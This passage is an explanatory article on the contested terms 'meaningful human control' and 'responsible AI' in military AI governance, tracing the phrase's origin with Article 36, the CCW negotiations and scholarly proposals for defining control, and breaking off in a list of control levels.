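# "Meaningful human control" and "responsible AI" as contested terms in the governance of military AI

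## What are the two terms about, and which rules and forums do they belong to?

Governments, armed forces, campaigners and companies use the phrases "meaningful human control" and "responsible AI" when they argue about artificial intelligence (AI) in war, but neither phrase has a universally accepted definition. The British campaign group Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013 as a name for the control that people ought to keep over the use of force. "Responsible AI" is a label for AI that an organisation develops and uses under principles it has announced. These principles vary between organisations, but they commonly include accountability, reliability and traceability (being able to find out afterwards how a system reached its output).

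On 4 September 2026, states meeting in Geneva adopted by consensus a text that makes "control and human judgment" a requirement for autonomous weapons. Earlier that day, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey had stated for the record that those words create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. The following week, according to the United Nations transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that each state should decide the forms of control for itself, while Austria said that humans must always remain in control.

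### Autonomous weapons and their neighbours

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated by a person, selects and engages (attacks) targets without human intervention. UN documents usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch explains in *UN* (2025) that software identifies a target from camera images, radar signatures, heat shapes and other sensor data, and the weapon then fires without an operator's approval or review. The definition does not depend on what the weapon looks like, and some autonomous weapons do not rely on AI, as the news outlet Anews points out.

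A warship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, is an old example. Its radar searches the sky, its software identifies threats by their speed and course, and the gun tracks them and fires. A sailor switches the gun to automatic and can switch it off. But a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, so nobody has time to approve each burst.

A weapon's type is a poor guide to whether it is autonomous. A loitering munition, for example, is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the last century, homes in on radar signals and dives onto the transmitter. Its crew choose the search area and the launch time, but not which radar it destroys or when. Many other loitering munitions send video to an operator, who picks the target and orders the dive, and in that mode they are not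 autonomous weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, objects to autonomous weapons partly because of this gap between launching and striking. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the ICRC says users "likely will not know who or what will be struck", or when and where. That describes the Harpy much better than the ship's gun, whose crew know where the gun is and roughly what it will shoot at. The same definition covers both weapons, though they raise very different levels of concern.

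Remotely piloted drones are a separate category because a pilot, who may be a continent away, watches the video and decides when to release the weapon. Ukrainian civilians have reported drones "hunting" them on the way to the shops, and WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that people still steer those drones from a distance. The same report cites experts who think weapons that choose their own targets are months away, whereas the ICRC calls autonomous weapons "already a reality". The disagreement is partly about definitions, since the Harpy has met the functional definition for decades, and partly about facts that outsiders can rarely check. Anews observes that public information does not always establish how much a person did in a given attack.

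Decision-support systems are software that proposes targets or actions to a person who formally decides. Such a program might combine phone records, drone footage and informants' reports into a ranked list of buildings. An officer approves one of them, and a pilot bombs it. No autonomous weapon is involved, yet the officer may have done little more than accept what was on the screen. Rules that apply only to autonomous weapons do not reach this software, but principles for "responsible AI" usually do, because they cover military AI of every kind, including intelligence analysis and logistics.

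### In, on and out of the loop

People often sort these systems by the human's role in the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only when a person orders that attack, as with the remotely piloted drone. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with the ship's gun in automatic mode. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody intervenes after activation, as with the Harpy once it has left its launcher.

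The labels describe a person's position in a sequence, but not what the person knows, how much time they have, or whether refusing is a real option. An officer who must approve every strike is in the loop, even with only twenty seconds for each and nothing to go on but a map reference and a score. A crew is out of the loop if it launches a radar-seeking munition over empty desert, having confirmed that only enemy air defences transmit there, and sets it to crash harmlessly after half an hour. Yet the crew arguably has more say over who dies than the officer does. A supervisor on the loop has a veto, but little chance to use it if the event lasts only four seconds.

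The labels still have some meaning. Only a person who looks at the individual target can notice that a soldier has just raised his hands. Being in the loop gives someone the chance to catch the mistake of attacking him, but whether they can do so depends on factors the label omits.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. The rules that matter most here are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

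*Distinction* requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects, so a pilot may bomb a tank depot but not a bakery. *Proportionality* forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Destroying one parked army lorry, for example, does not justify bringing down the block of flats beside it. *Precautions in attack* require commanders to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, so a commander who can bomb a bridge at three in the morning, when it is empty, should not bomb it at rush hour.

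A related rule protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU she doubts that current technology can read the contextual signals that distinguish these soldiers from those still fighting.

The fourth duty, set out in Article 36 of the Protocol, comes before any fighting. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Before a ministry buys a new rocket, for example, its lawyers ask whether it can be aimed accurately enough to spare a village next to a barracks. The campaign group Article 36 takes its name from this provision. How states define an autonomous weapon affects what they must review. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), argues that the September 2026 wording could cover sensors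 and analytical software that are not themselves weapons, merely because they may supply information to an autonomous weapon.

Turkey and the United States have not joined the Protocol, although the US Defense Department reviews new weapons under its own rules. Most governments and courts also treat distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

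The Straits Times article *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reports that states in the Geneva talks agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. The duties fall on states and individuals, never on machines. These duties are difficult to apply because proportionality and precautions require judgments about circumstances, which can change after a weapon is activated. Someone who fires a rifle makes those judgments about a target in view, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon makes them in advance, about a target the weapon has yet to find. "Meaningful human control" is one proposed name for the limit on how far in advance, and how generally, a person may make those judgments.

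Russia and the United States hold that existing law suffices. The ICRC holds that IHL already restricts these weapons but leaves some questions open, and that states therefore need new binding rules. Both sides can cite the same three principles, because none specifies when a human must look at the target.

"Responsible AI" is less closely tied to international humanitarian law (IHL). Traceability and reliability are engineering and management standards. They may help an army comply with IHL, but the treaties do not list them as duties, and a ministry that adopts them as policy can later drop them. They are also hard to get into legal texts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states removed both words from the September text before adopting it.

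### Where states negotiate

The main forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, which has 128 parties. Each of its protocols restricts one class of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A protocol binds the states that accept it, so states can use the CCW to make law.

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide only by consensus, so one objecting state can stop a proposal that all the others support. They still managed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had begun to use them widely, and the ICRC holds up that ban as the model for autonomous weapons. On landmines, governments that had lost patience with the UN process negotiated the Ottawa Convention outside it.

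Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly exploiting the consensus rule to block treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. Defenders of the rule answer that it keeps the states that build these weapons in the negotiations, and that a treaty without them would mostly bind states with no such weapons to give up. The history of the Ottawa Convention on landmines partly supports both sides. The United States never ratified it, yet according to WGCU it gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles. But The Straits Times reports that European states have recently left the convention because of Russian threats.

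Within the CCW, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and the formal group has met since 2017. Its members are government delegations rather than independent specialists, and every CCW party may attend, along with international and non-governmental organisations. The GGE cannot make law. It writes reports and recommendations, also by consensus. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result should become a treaty. On the day before the September adoption, France reminded the other delegations that the text "is not a treaty" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, transcript).

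Instead of opening negotiations on that text, the CCW's review conference of November 2026 gave the GGE two more years and asked it to recommend in 2028 what legal form an instrument should take. More than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference, according to a count by the coalition Stop Killer Robots reported by Anews.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block it. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions. Such resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can also convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, which binds the states that join it. It did this for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

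"Responsible AI" has its own forum, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023. Governments, companies and researchers attend, and the summits produce documents that states may endorse without taking on any legal obligation. The summits cover all military AI, including decision-support systems, while the GGE deals with a narrower set of machines. The GGE can make binding law, but the need for consensus holds it back.

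### Vague, ambiguous, contested

Both phrases are unclear, and a term can be unclear in more than one way.

A term is *vague* when it has no sharp boundary, as with "tall", since no exact height makes a man tall. It is *ambiguous* when it has several meanings, as "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. It is *contested* when the parties argue over which meaning is right. Suppose two sisters dividing their mother's estate both want a "fair" split, but one means equal halves and the other means more for the daughter who nursed her. They understand each other, and giving the two ideas separate names would not settle the dispute, because the will requires a "fair" split and the meaning of that word determines how much each sister gets.

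"Meaningful human control" can be unclear in all these ways. "Meaningful" is vague because it doesn't specify, for example, how many seconds an officer must spend on a proposed target. Negotiators could fix that by picking a number, as legislators do when they replace "too fast" with a speed limit. "Control" is ambiguous because it could refer to the single strike or to the design, testing and time limits of the weapon, and a longer sentence would make clear which is meant. "Responsible" is also ambiguous. It can mean careful, as in "a responsible driver", or answerable, as in "the driver responsible for the crash", so an army can be responsible in the first sense and still leave nobody answerable when its AI fails.

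Turkey's statement of 4 September partly concerns an ambiguity that drafters could in principle resolve by saying that "control" need not mean direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Drafting alone cannot settle the disagreement between Austria and Russia, because any clearer wording would have to favour one position over the other. Austria asked for legal clarity in place of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", while Russia wanted to leave the methods of control to each state.

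## Where did "meaningful human control" come from, and why did it spread?

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But his ministry's 2011 guidance on unmanned aircraft described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. It said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and "entirely legal" so long as the system could properly assess distinction, proportionality and the other legal principles.

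The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from a commentary on those two statements, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). The group welcomed the minister's promise but found a loophole in it. Somebody sets limits on the mission of even the most independent weapon, if only by entering an area and a kind of target, and a government could call this "human control" without breaking the promise. Article 36 objected that setting such limits "alone is clearly not sufficient human control", and it added the word "meaningful" to close the loophole.

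Article 36 wanted the government to "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks", to pledge more firmly not to develop fully autonomous weapons, and to admit that the world needed a treaty to prohibit them. It then outlined what the control would involve, allowing that its list might be incomplete. The operator and the planners would need adequate information about the target area, why an object had come up as a target, and what the weapon would do in that area. A person would have to start the attack by a positive action. The people who weighed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the result.

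The words "over individual attacks" mattered as much as the word "meaningful". Article 36 (2014) later explained that commanders make legal judgments about each attack, so a person must control each one. One attack may hit several objects, such as the tanks in a column. But if a weapon carried out a series of attacks, each requiring a new assessment of the target and its surroundings, human control would no longer be meaningful, even if someone had launched the weapon carefully.

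Masoud Zamani, an international lawyer, finds the 2013 paper confusing because the phrase first names a duty for Britain to accept and then becomes a test for which weapons to ban (*How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?*, Lieber Institute, 2025). He is right about the two uses, but Article 36 soon connected them. Its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems* (2014) proposed a treaty with a "positive obligation" to keep control, which would by itself prohibit weapons that lacked it. The duty and the ban do not match exactly, because the duty concerns how people use a weapon and the ban concerns the weapon itself, which may be under adequate control over a desert but not over a town.

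### From London to Geneva

Article 36 published its paper on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to its *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). By November, when the parties to the CCW were deciding whether to take up the subject, Article 36 had prepared a memorandum for them, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). In it, the group turned the demand it had made of Britain into a question for every state: "what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks?"

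The memorandum addressed that question by describing two extremes. At one, a weapon roamed at will and killed people without reporting back, which no state was likely to defend. At the other, a person was in the loop but "simply pressed a 'fire button' every time a light came on" and had no other information, so that person's presence did not guarantee meaningful control. Article 36 asked states to say at what point between these extremes control stops being meaningful.

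Article 36 used an existing weapon as a test case. Soldiers fire a sensor-fused munition over an area they have chosen, its sensors look for something like the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. Nobody intervenes after launch, so it could also strike a school bus with a hot engine. Article 36 did not conclude that such weapons were beyond control, arguing that a commander can be expected to know what else is in the area if it is small and the search is short. So in the phrase's first year, the organisation that coined it already placed part of the control in decisions that people make before launch.

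On 14 November 2013, Article 36 (2013) urged the delegates to concentrate on defining meaningful human control and to avoid a debate "wholly focused on hypothetical scenarios". Human Rights Watch (2013) used the phrase at the same meeting, but asked for meaningful human control "over targeting and kill decisions", which is not quite the same as control over attacks. The next day, the parties agreed to begin discussions in 2014.

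Article 36 updated its memorandum for the first meeting of experts, held from 13 to 16 May 2014. It asked delegations to reaffirm that people must exercise "meaningful (or sufficient or appropriate)" control, to explain how they controlled the weapons they already had and how their national policies defined control, and to support a ban on weapons without such control. In the group's view, the details could follow once states accepted that control must be "meaningful not formulaic". By then the group could also quote Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who had said in Florence that April that humans should "retain meaningful control over each decision to launch a potentially deadly attack".

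Accounts differ on how well the phrase was received in May. *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, called the need for such control the "primary point of common ground". Heyns was more cautious, writing to the Arms Control Association that the idea had attracted a lot of interest and "has to be developed further". The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reported that many states had welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion while others thought it needed more study.

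Later that year, UNIDIR devoted a paper to the phrase, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), and credited Article 36 with coining it. "Human control" by itself was older: a group of experts on robotic weapons had warned of losing it in 2010, and the Pentagon had used the words in a 2012 directive. UNIDIR also noticed that people were already dropping "over individual attacks", so that one speaker might mean control over a weapon system and another control over a single strike. It asked everyone who used the phrase to say what the control was over. UNIDIR recommended the phrase as a way of organising talks, but said states would have to work out what it required in practice before they could build an international norm on it.

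### What the adjective was for

Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, spent the next two years developing the idea with Heather Roff, a scholar of war and technology. In April 2016, Moyes and Roff told delegates in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that they would often use "human control" and "meaningful human control" as synonyms. They explained that the word "meaningful" mainly indicated that the concept still had to be defined collectively. They based the requirement on two premises, which restate the extremes of 2013: a machine applying force with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable, and a person who presses a button on a computer's cue, without understanding, is not exercising control in any substantive sense. They called everything in between "a space for discussion and negotiation" and expected many of the answers to be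 political.

Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (November 2017) described "meaningful human control" as "a placeholder", a term people adopt before they agree on its content. The phrase stood for a recognition that some human control is necessary and that its limits still need to be worked out. Article 36 thought "sufficient", "adequate" or "necessary" would also serve, though it saw small differences between them. For example, "meaningful" arguably allows for wider concerns about human dignity, while "sufficient" suggests a minimum.

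The history is a little messier than that account. In 2013 Article 36 wanted a "robust definition" at the centre of efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, and one of the two things it asked the British government to do was "elaborate" the concept. It left the content open because it wanted governments to supply it, and it seems to have expected them to do so promptly. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Roff recalls a more tactical purpose, saying that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept" for getting states to discuss a ban. This is one colleague's memory of a private remark, but it is consistent with what the group published. The summary introducing Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* recommends the form and nature of human control as "the most useful starting point" for discussion.

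### Why governments took it up

*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by the campaigners at Human Rights Watch and the IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, provides the best early measure of the spread. It reviewed the statements that states had posted from the first two expert meetings and found that at least nine states referred to human control in 2014 and at least 27 in 2015.

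The count is generous because it includes states that said "appropriate" or "effective" control, as well as Israel, which considered a requirement of meaningful human control unnecessary. But several governments used the exact words in April 2015. Denmark declared that "all use of force must remain under meaningful human control", the Czech Republic said the same of any decision to end a life, and Croatia thought a ban on weapons without such control should not be unthinkable. The Netherlands called the notion important for the discussion. In November 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights applied the phrase to any machine autonomy in selecting human targets, and in February 2016 two UN special rapporteurs recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control. Among scholars, the roboticist Noel Sharkey was an early user of the phrase, and he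 is quoted in the campaign's response to the CCW decision of November 2013, reprinted in Scoop's *Time for international action on killer robots*.

One explanation for the phrase's spread is that governments could use it without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon was. As late as November 2017, according to Article 36, the CCW had no working definition of LAWS. States disagreed about whether the term covered a broad class of weapons or only the unacceptable ones, and some wanted the definition to imply that such weapons did not yet exist. Denmark could demand human control over all force without taking a side in these disputes, and its diplomats did not need to understand sensors or software. UNIDIR listed that accessibility among the phrase's advantages, and Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* gives it as a reason why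 many states warmed to human control but not to a ban.

The phrase also sets a requirement, whereas a ban only forbids. Five states called for a ban at the first expert meeting, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014): Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. By November 2015 there were nine. Human Rights Watch and IHRC name thirteen states that called human control necessary at the first two expert meetings. These thirteen are a fairer comparison than the 27 that mentioned the concept, since mentioning it commits a government to very little. Thirteen is not many more than nine, but the two groups barely overlapped. Eight of the thirteen were European countries, including Germany, Spain and Sweden, and only the Holy See was also on the list of states calling for a ban.

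Both supporters and opponents of new law could use the term. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argued that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee meaningful human control. In 2017, the Netherlands rejected any fully autonomous weapon without meaningful human control, but held that this standard already follows from existing law and practice, and partly for that reason saw no need for a specific new rule. The United States and Israel, however, preferred to speak of "appropriate" human judgment.

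It is harder to show that governments were drawn to the phrase because "meaningful" excludes a person who merely presses a button. If they had been, we would expect them to have kept the adjective, but many dropped it. South Africa supported "necessary" human control in 2016. Canada mentioned meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment side by side, as if either would do. Germany and France wrote of "sufficient" control in 2017. The noun "control" seems to have mattered more than the adjective. Still, a government that puts any of these adjectives before "human control" concedes that a human presence may not be enough, which Lord Astor had not conceded in his 2013 promise.

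A more cynical explanation is that the phrase spread because an organised campaign kept repeating it, but this can be only part of the reason. The campaign sent 40 people to the first expert meeting and held side events every day, and Article 36 wrote papers for one meeting after another. By the third meeting, in April 2016, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) called the phrase a "touchstone" of the debate. This effort surely explains how delegates came to hear the phrase. But the same people were calling for a ban at the same meetings, and fewer governments took that up.

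### Appealing but empty?

Doubts about the phrase arose almost as soon as it came into use. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), an address from the opening day of the first expert meeting, participants in expert discussions had recognised the importance of human control over selecting and attacking targets, but there was "less clarity" on what would make it meaningful. UNIDIR found the idea "intuitively appealing even if the concept is not precisely defined", and warned that "meaningful" is an inherently subjective word. In 2015 the Czech delegation endorsed the phrase, then admitted that the challenging part was to establish what it would entail. Japan remarked that consensus would not be easy.

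Too strict a definition would also have a practical problem, because it would outlaw ordinary equipment. The weapons analyst Paul Scharre, whom UNIDIR cites, noted that large numbers of uncontroversial existing weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the May 2014 meeting. Armies would have good reason to resist such a definition, which may be part of why the phrase was more popular without one.

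When some states complained in November 2015 that the concept was vague, Article 36 said it was surprised. In Article 36's *An urgent priority for humanity* (2015), its representative Thomas Nash observed that some of these states had also given assurances that weapons would always be under human control. He argued that a government that gives such an assurance must have something in mind and should be able to explain it. This is a good debating point, but it works only against governments that had given the assurance.

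Article 36 (2016) went further the following spring. It wrote that critics who "fixate" on the word "meaningful" "miss the point", because "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" all leave open the same question of what control people must have. The group also suspected some diplomats were simply uneasy with policy language that governments had not initiated. UNIDIR had already defended the term more gently, noting that states had put "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" into the law of war without defining either. These replies refute the idea that a better adjective would have helped, but they don't answer the complaint that nobody had agreed on the control itself. Article 36 did not claim otherwise, and it wanted states to work out that agreement next.

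About a decade after the phrase first appeared, Roff complained that people had misunderstood the word "control". In her piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she wrote that it meant "a set of processes and rules, rather than physical control over weapons systems". These cover how armies design and test a weapon, who may authorise its use and within what limits, and who answers for it afterwards. Too many people, she thought, argued as if someone had to pull a trigger for every shot. She pointed out that no soldier has ever had physical control of a weapon after releasing it, whether from a sling or a missile silo. Insisting on physical control can also lead people to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system that would do less harm.

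The early papers mostly support her. The sensor-fused munition of 2013 continues its flight without direct human control, and Roff and Moyes wrote in 2016 of control before, during and after the fighting. But Article 36 had also required "a positive action by a human operator", and a delegate who read those words could reasonably have pictured a person at a console. Human Rights Watch and IHRC adopted the stricter reading deliberately. They took the phrase to mean control over the selection and engagement of targets, with a commander or operator who "would choose when weapons fire on targets". UNIDIR had noted in 2014 that some people would expect an operator to decide on each attack, while others would accept reliable design as sufficient control.

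## What would make human control meaningful?

Scholars have tried to specify what diplomats left open. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics worried about military robots, made an early and very strict proposal at the expert meeting of May 2014. ICRAC wanted the commander or operator to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and to be able to react to any changes since the planning. That person should also think actively about the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether the strike is necessary and whom else it may hurt. Finally, somebody should be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

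*A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) quotes ICRAC's conditions in order to reject them. Even ordinary artillery would fail them, since nobody can call back a shell. Most other accounts are less demanding than ICRAC's, though they disagree about which requirements to drop.

### What the person deciding must know

Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, begins with the weapons that armies already use. In an essay for Just Security, they argued that a definition that would outlaw these weapons must have left out whatever is new about autonomy.

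Their test case there is a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, knows nothing except what sensors and processors report, and leaves the steering of the missile to computers. Horowitz and Scharre hold that the pilot has meaningful control all the same. From cases like this they derive three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
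- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have had proper training.

The components address three fears that the two writers found among campaigners: that nobody would be accountable, that people would shift the moral responsibility for killing onto a machine, and that weapons would run out of control. A person who decides consciously and with adequate information remains legally and morally responsible. Testing and training guard against loss of control.

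The word "enough" leaves room for dispute. Crootof predicts that states would stop arguing about "meaningful" and start arguing about what counts as sufficient information or proper training. The method is also a problem, because a standard drawn from current practice will tend to approve that practice and may offer little guidance on a weapon that departs from it. In a statement to the CCW that April, CNAS (2015) acknowledged that the components help to explain how people control weapons that are *not* autonomous, and it took no position on whether states should adopt the concept. Zamani adds that training is evidence of the operator's competence but not of anything about the system. A well-trained crew can still launch a weapon whose behaviour it cannot influence.

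*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) emphasises knowledge even more, holding that operators have meaningful control when they know that the system is reliable and suits the context. The paper's example is an expert archer who sets up the shot, feels the wind change and shoots during a lull. If the arrow had stabilisers that returned it to the line the archer chose, no human would control it any more, but it would still do what the archer intended. The paper raises the question of whether the law of war would count that as control. Unlike this arrow, the Harpy also picks the target.

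### The law as a floor

Crootof, a legal scholar, argues that meaningful human control can usefully add to the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, but that nobody should read it in a way that weakens them. She calls these rules an "interpretative floor". She does not offer her own list of what makes control meaningful.

Crootof's reason is that more control can mean more harm, as Roff later argued with her example of the mortar. A rule like ICRAC's could lead a commander to use a crewed bomber when a precision-guided munition could often do the job with less explosive and put fewer bystanders at risk. If a ship's defensive gun had to wait for a person's "active cognitive participation", the delay could get the crew killed. Crootof would therefore reject outright any definition that increases control but puts soldiers and civilians in greater danger.

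Her mention of soldiers goes beyond her own minimum standard, because the three rules mainly protect civilians, and an attacker cannot satisfy them just by keeping its own troops safe. More importantly, a minimum standard can only rule definitions out. A ministry cannot use it to decide how much control is enough, and a machine that obeyed the three rules without any human involvement would also meet it.

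Crootof also does not think that human control would settle who is accountable for a mistake. Human Rights Watch had argued that a duty of control would close the "accountability gap", the possibility that an autonomous weapon might cause what looks like a war crime and leave nobody to prosecute. Crootof responds that a trained and well-informed operator may launch a thoroughly tested weapon that then does something unexpected and terrible. Because nobody acted wilfully, nobody would be liable under international criminal law as she reads it. She proposes a separate system of "war torts" to establish the fault of states and compensate victims.

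### Control before, during and after

Roff and Moyes consider control before, during and after an attack, not just at the moment of launch. Before a war, designers, testers and buyers should produce weapons that are predictable, reliable and transparent, and that fail gracefully. During an attack, the commander needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the surroundings, and must act while that information still holds. Somebody or something must also be able to intervene in time. Afterwards, there must be a way to hold people to account, and expecting this also changes how people behave beforehand. The stages depend on each other, because a commander in the field cannot make up for a weapon that nobody tested, and investigators can do little if nobody was clearly in charge.

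Even with this long view, Roff and Moyes insist that a person must apply legal judgment at the tactical level, where units carry out particular attacks, and that orders from those running the campaign or the war cannot replace that judgment. They infer this from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Like Article 36's earlier papers, they require a human decision for each new attack. They fear that without this rule, armies will stretch the word "attack" until a single order covers a whole region, and the commander who gives it will know almost nothing about what the weapon will meet there.

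Their requirement for intervention is surprisingly loose. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention may come from "another system, process, or human". A munition that switches itself off when its sensors fail could meet this requirement, though ICRAC would hardly have accepted that as a substitute for an alert commander.

Roff and Moyes base their scheme on the single attack, but they concede that the law does not say in practical terms where one attack ends and another begins. That leaves open how far apart the targets may be and how long the shooting may go on. They also admit that it may be hard to specify what is "sufficient" under each heading. Their account is therefore least definite on the questions that autonomous weapons make most difficult.

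Merel Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) spreads control even more widely. She drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to develop the argument in an earlier essay on the ICRC's blog, which does not speak for the organisation. In her example, an F-16 pilot must bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot receives a folder with a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a recommended weapon. The pilot then flies to a point from which the bomb can reach the target, and the computer suggests when to release it. The pilot presses the switch, probably without seeing the compound, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot does not gather intelligence or analyse the law at any stage.

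The pilot's role resembles that of a person who presses a button when a light comes on, yet an F-16 is not an autonomous weapon and nobody has proposed banning it. Intelligence staff found the compound, lawyers and commanders approved it as a target, and other specialists estimated the harm and chose the bomb. Ekelhof concludes that it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot has meaningful control. She would ask instead whether the military organisation as a whole ensures control over the critical decisions.

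The example suits her argument well because a compound stays where it is and the planners had time. She acknowledges that a pilot diverted to a fleeting target may learn very little, sometimes not even what kind of target it is. Control could also be spread so thinly that everybody contributed and nobody can answer for the result. Her case differs from an autonomous weapon in an important way, because the planners' contributions together amount to a decision to bomb that compound. When a weapon searches for its own target, the combined contributions of everyone involved may not include a decision to attack that target.

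### Tracking and tracing

The most influential philosophical account of meaningful human control does not require anyone to be present at the strike. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of the phrase. They based theirs on "guidance control", an idea from the debate about free will that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed to explain when people are responsible for what they do. Roughly, a person guides an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and that responds to reasons. A thief who would stop on seeing a policeman guides his action in this sense, while a compulsive thief who would carry on regardless does not.

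The idea yields two conditions when applied to machines. *Meaningful human control* (2021) explains *tracking* as the condition that the system of humans and AI together responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. One can check this by changing the reasons and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. An anti-tank mine explodes under a tank even if the crew has hung out a white flag, so it does not track the reason for sparing them. *Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

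These conditions explain why a person may control a weapon without being present, and why having someone at the button does not guarantee control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that tracking need not involve any direct human action. Tracking is technically demanding, though, because the system must perceive its surroundings well enough to pick out the features that matter. For example, a weapon whose sensor registers only radio waves cannot respond to the presence of children.

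*Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study with physicians about diagnostic software, observes that somebody has to decide whose moral reasons a system should track, and which ones, before anyone can test whether it does. That decision is awkward in a hospital and much harder in a war, where the people using a weapon and the people it targets both have reasons.

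A recent answer is that the reasons a system tracks must be good ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which is about autonomous software agents, not weapons, discusses the argument that tracking concerns "normative" reasons, meaning considerations that really count for or against an action, rather than whatever moves the user. On that view, a munition that perfectly served a commander's wish to destroy a village would not be under meaningful control. The paper also separates near reasons from distant ones and warns that a system can track the first perfectly while failing to track the second. Applied to weapons, this means that a munition could destroy every radar its crew wanted destroyed and still defeat the government's purpose, for example by hitting the radar of a neighbour the government hoped to keep out of the war.

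Insisting on good reasons does not resolve the difficulty, because states disagree about which reasons are good. Even when people agree on the reasons, those reasons may not settle the matter, a problem that *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) examines. Two honest lawyers can weigh the same expected harm against the same military advantage and reach different conclusions, which leaves it unclear what the weapon would have to do to track their reasons. *Meaningful human control* raises a more practical problem for engineers. It treats the two conditions as necessary and as useful high-level requirements, but says that nobody had yet described the general properties a system needs to meet them.

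### Different levels for different weapons

All the accounts so far apply one standard to every weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), think this is why proposals keep coming out too loose or too strict. They begin by asking what human control is for, and they find three purposes. It should act as a fail-safe when a weapon malfunctions. It should secure the legal conditions for holding someone responsible. And it should ensure that a moral agent, never a program, takes the decisions that affect people's lives, including the lives of enemy soldiers. They then adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

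- **Level 1:** a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **Level 2:** a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
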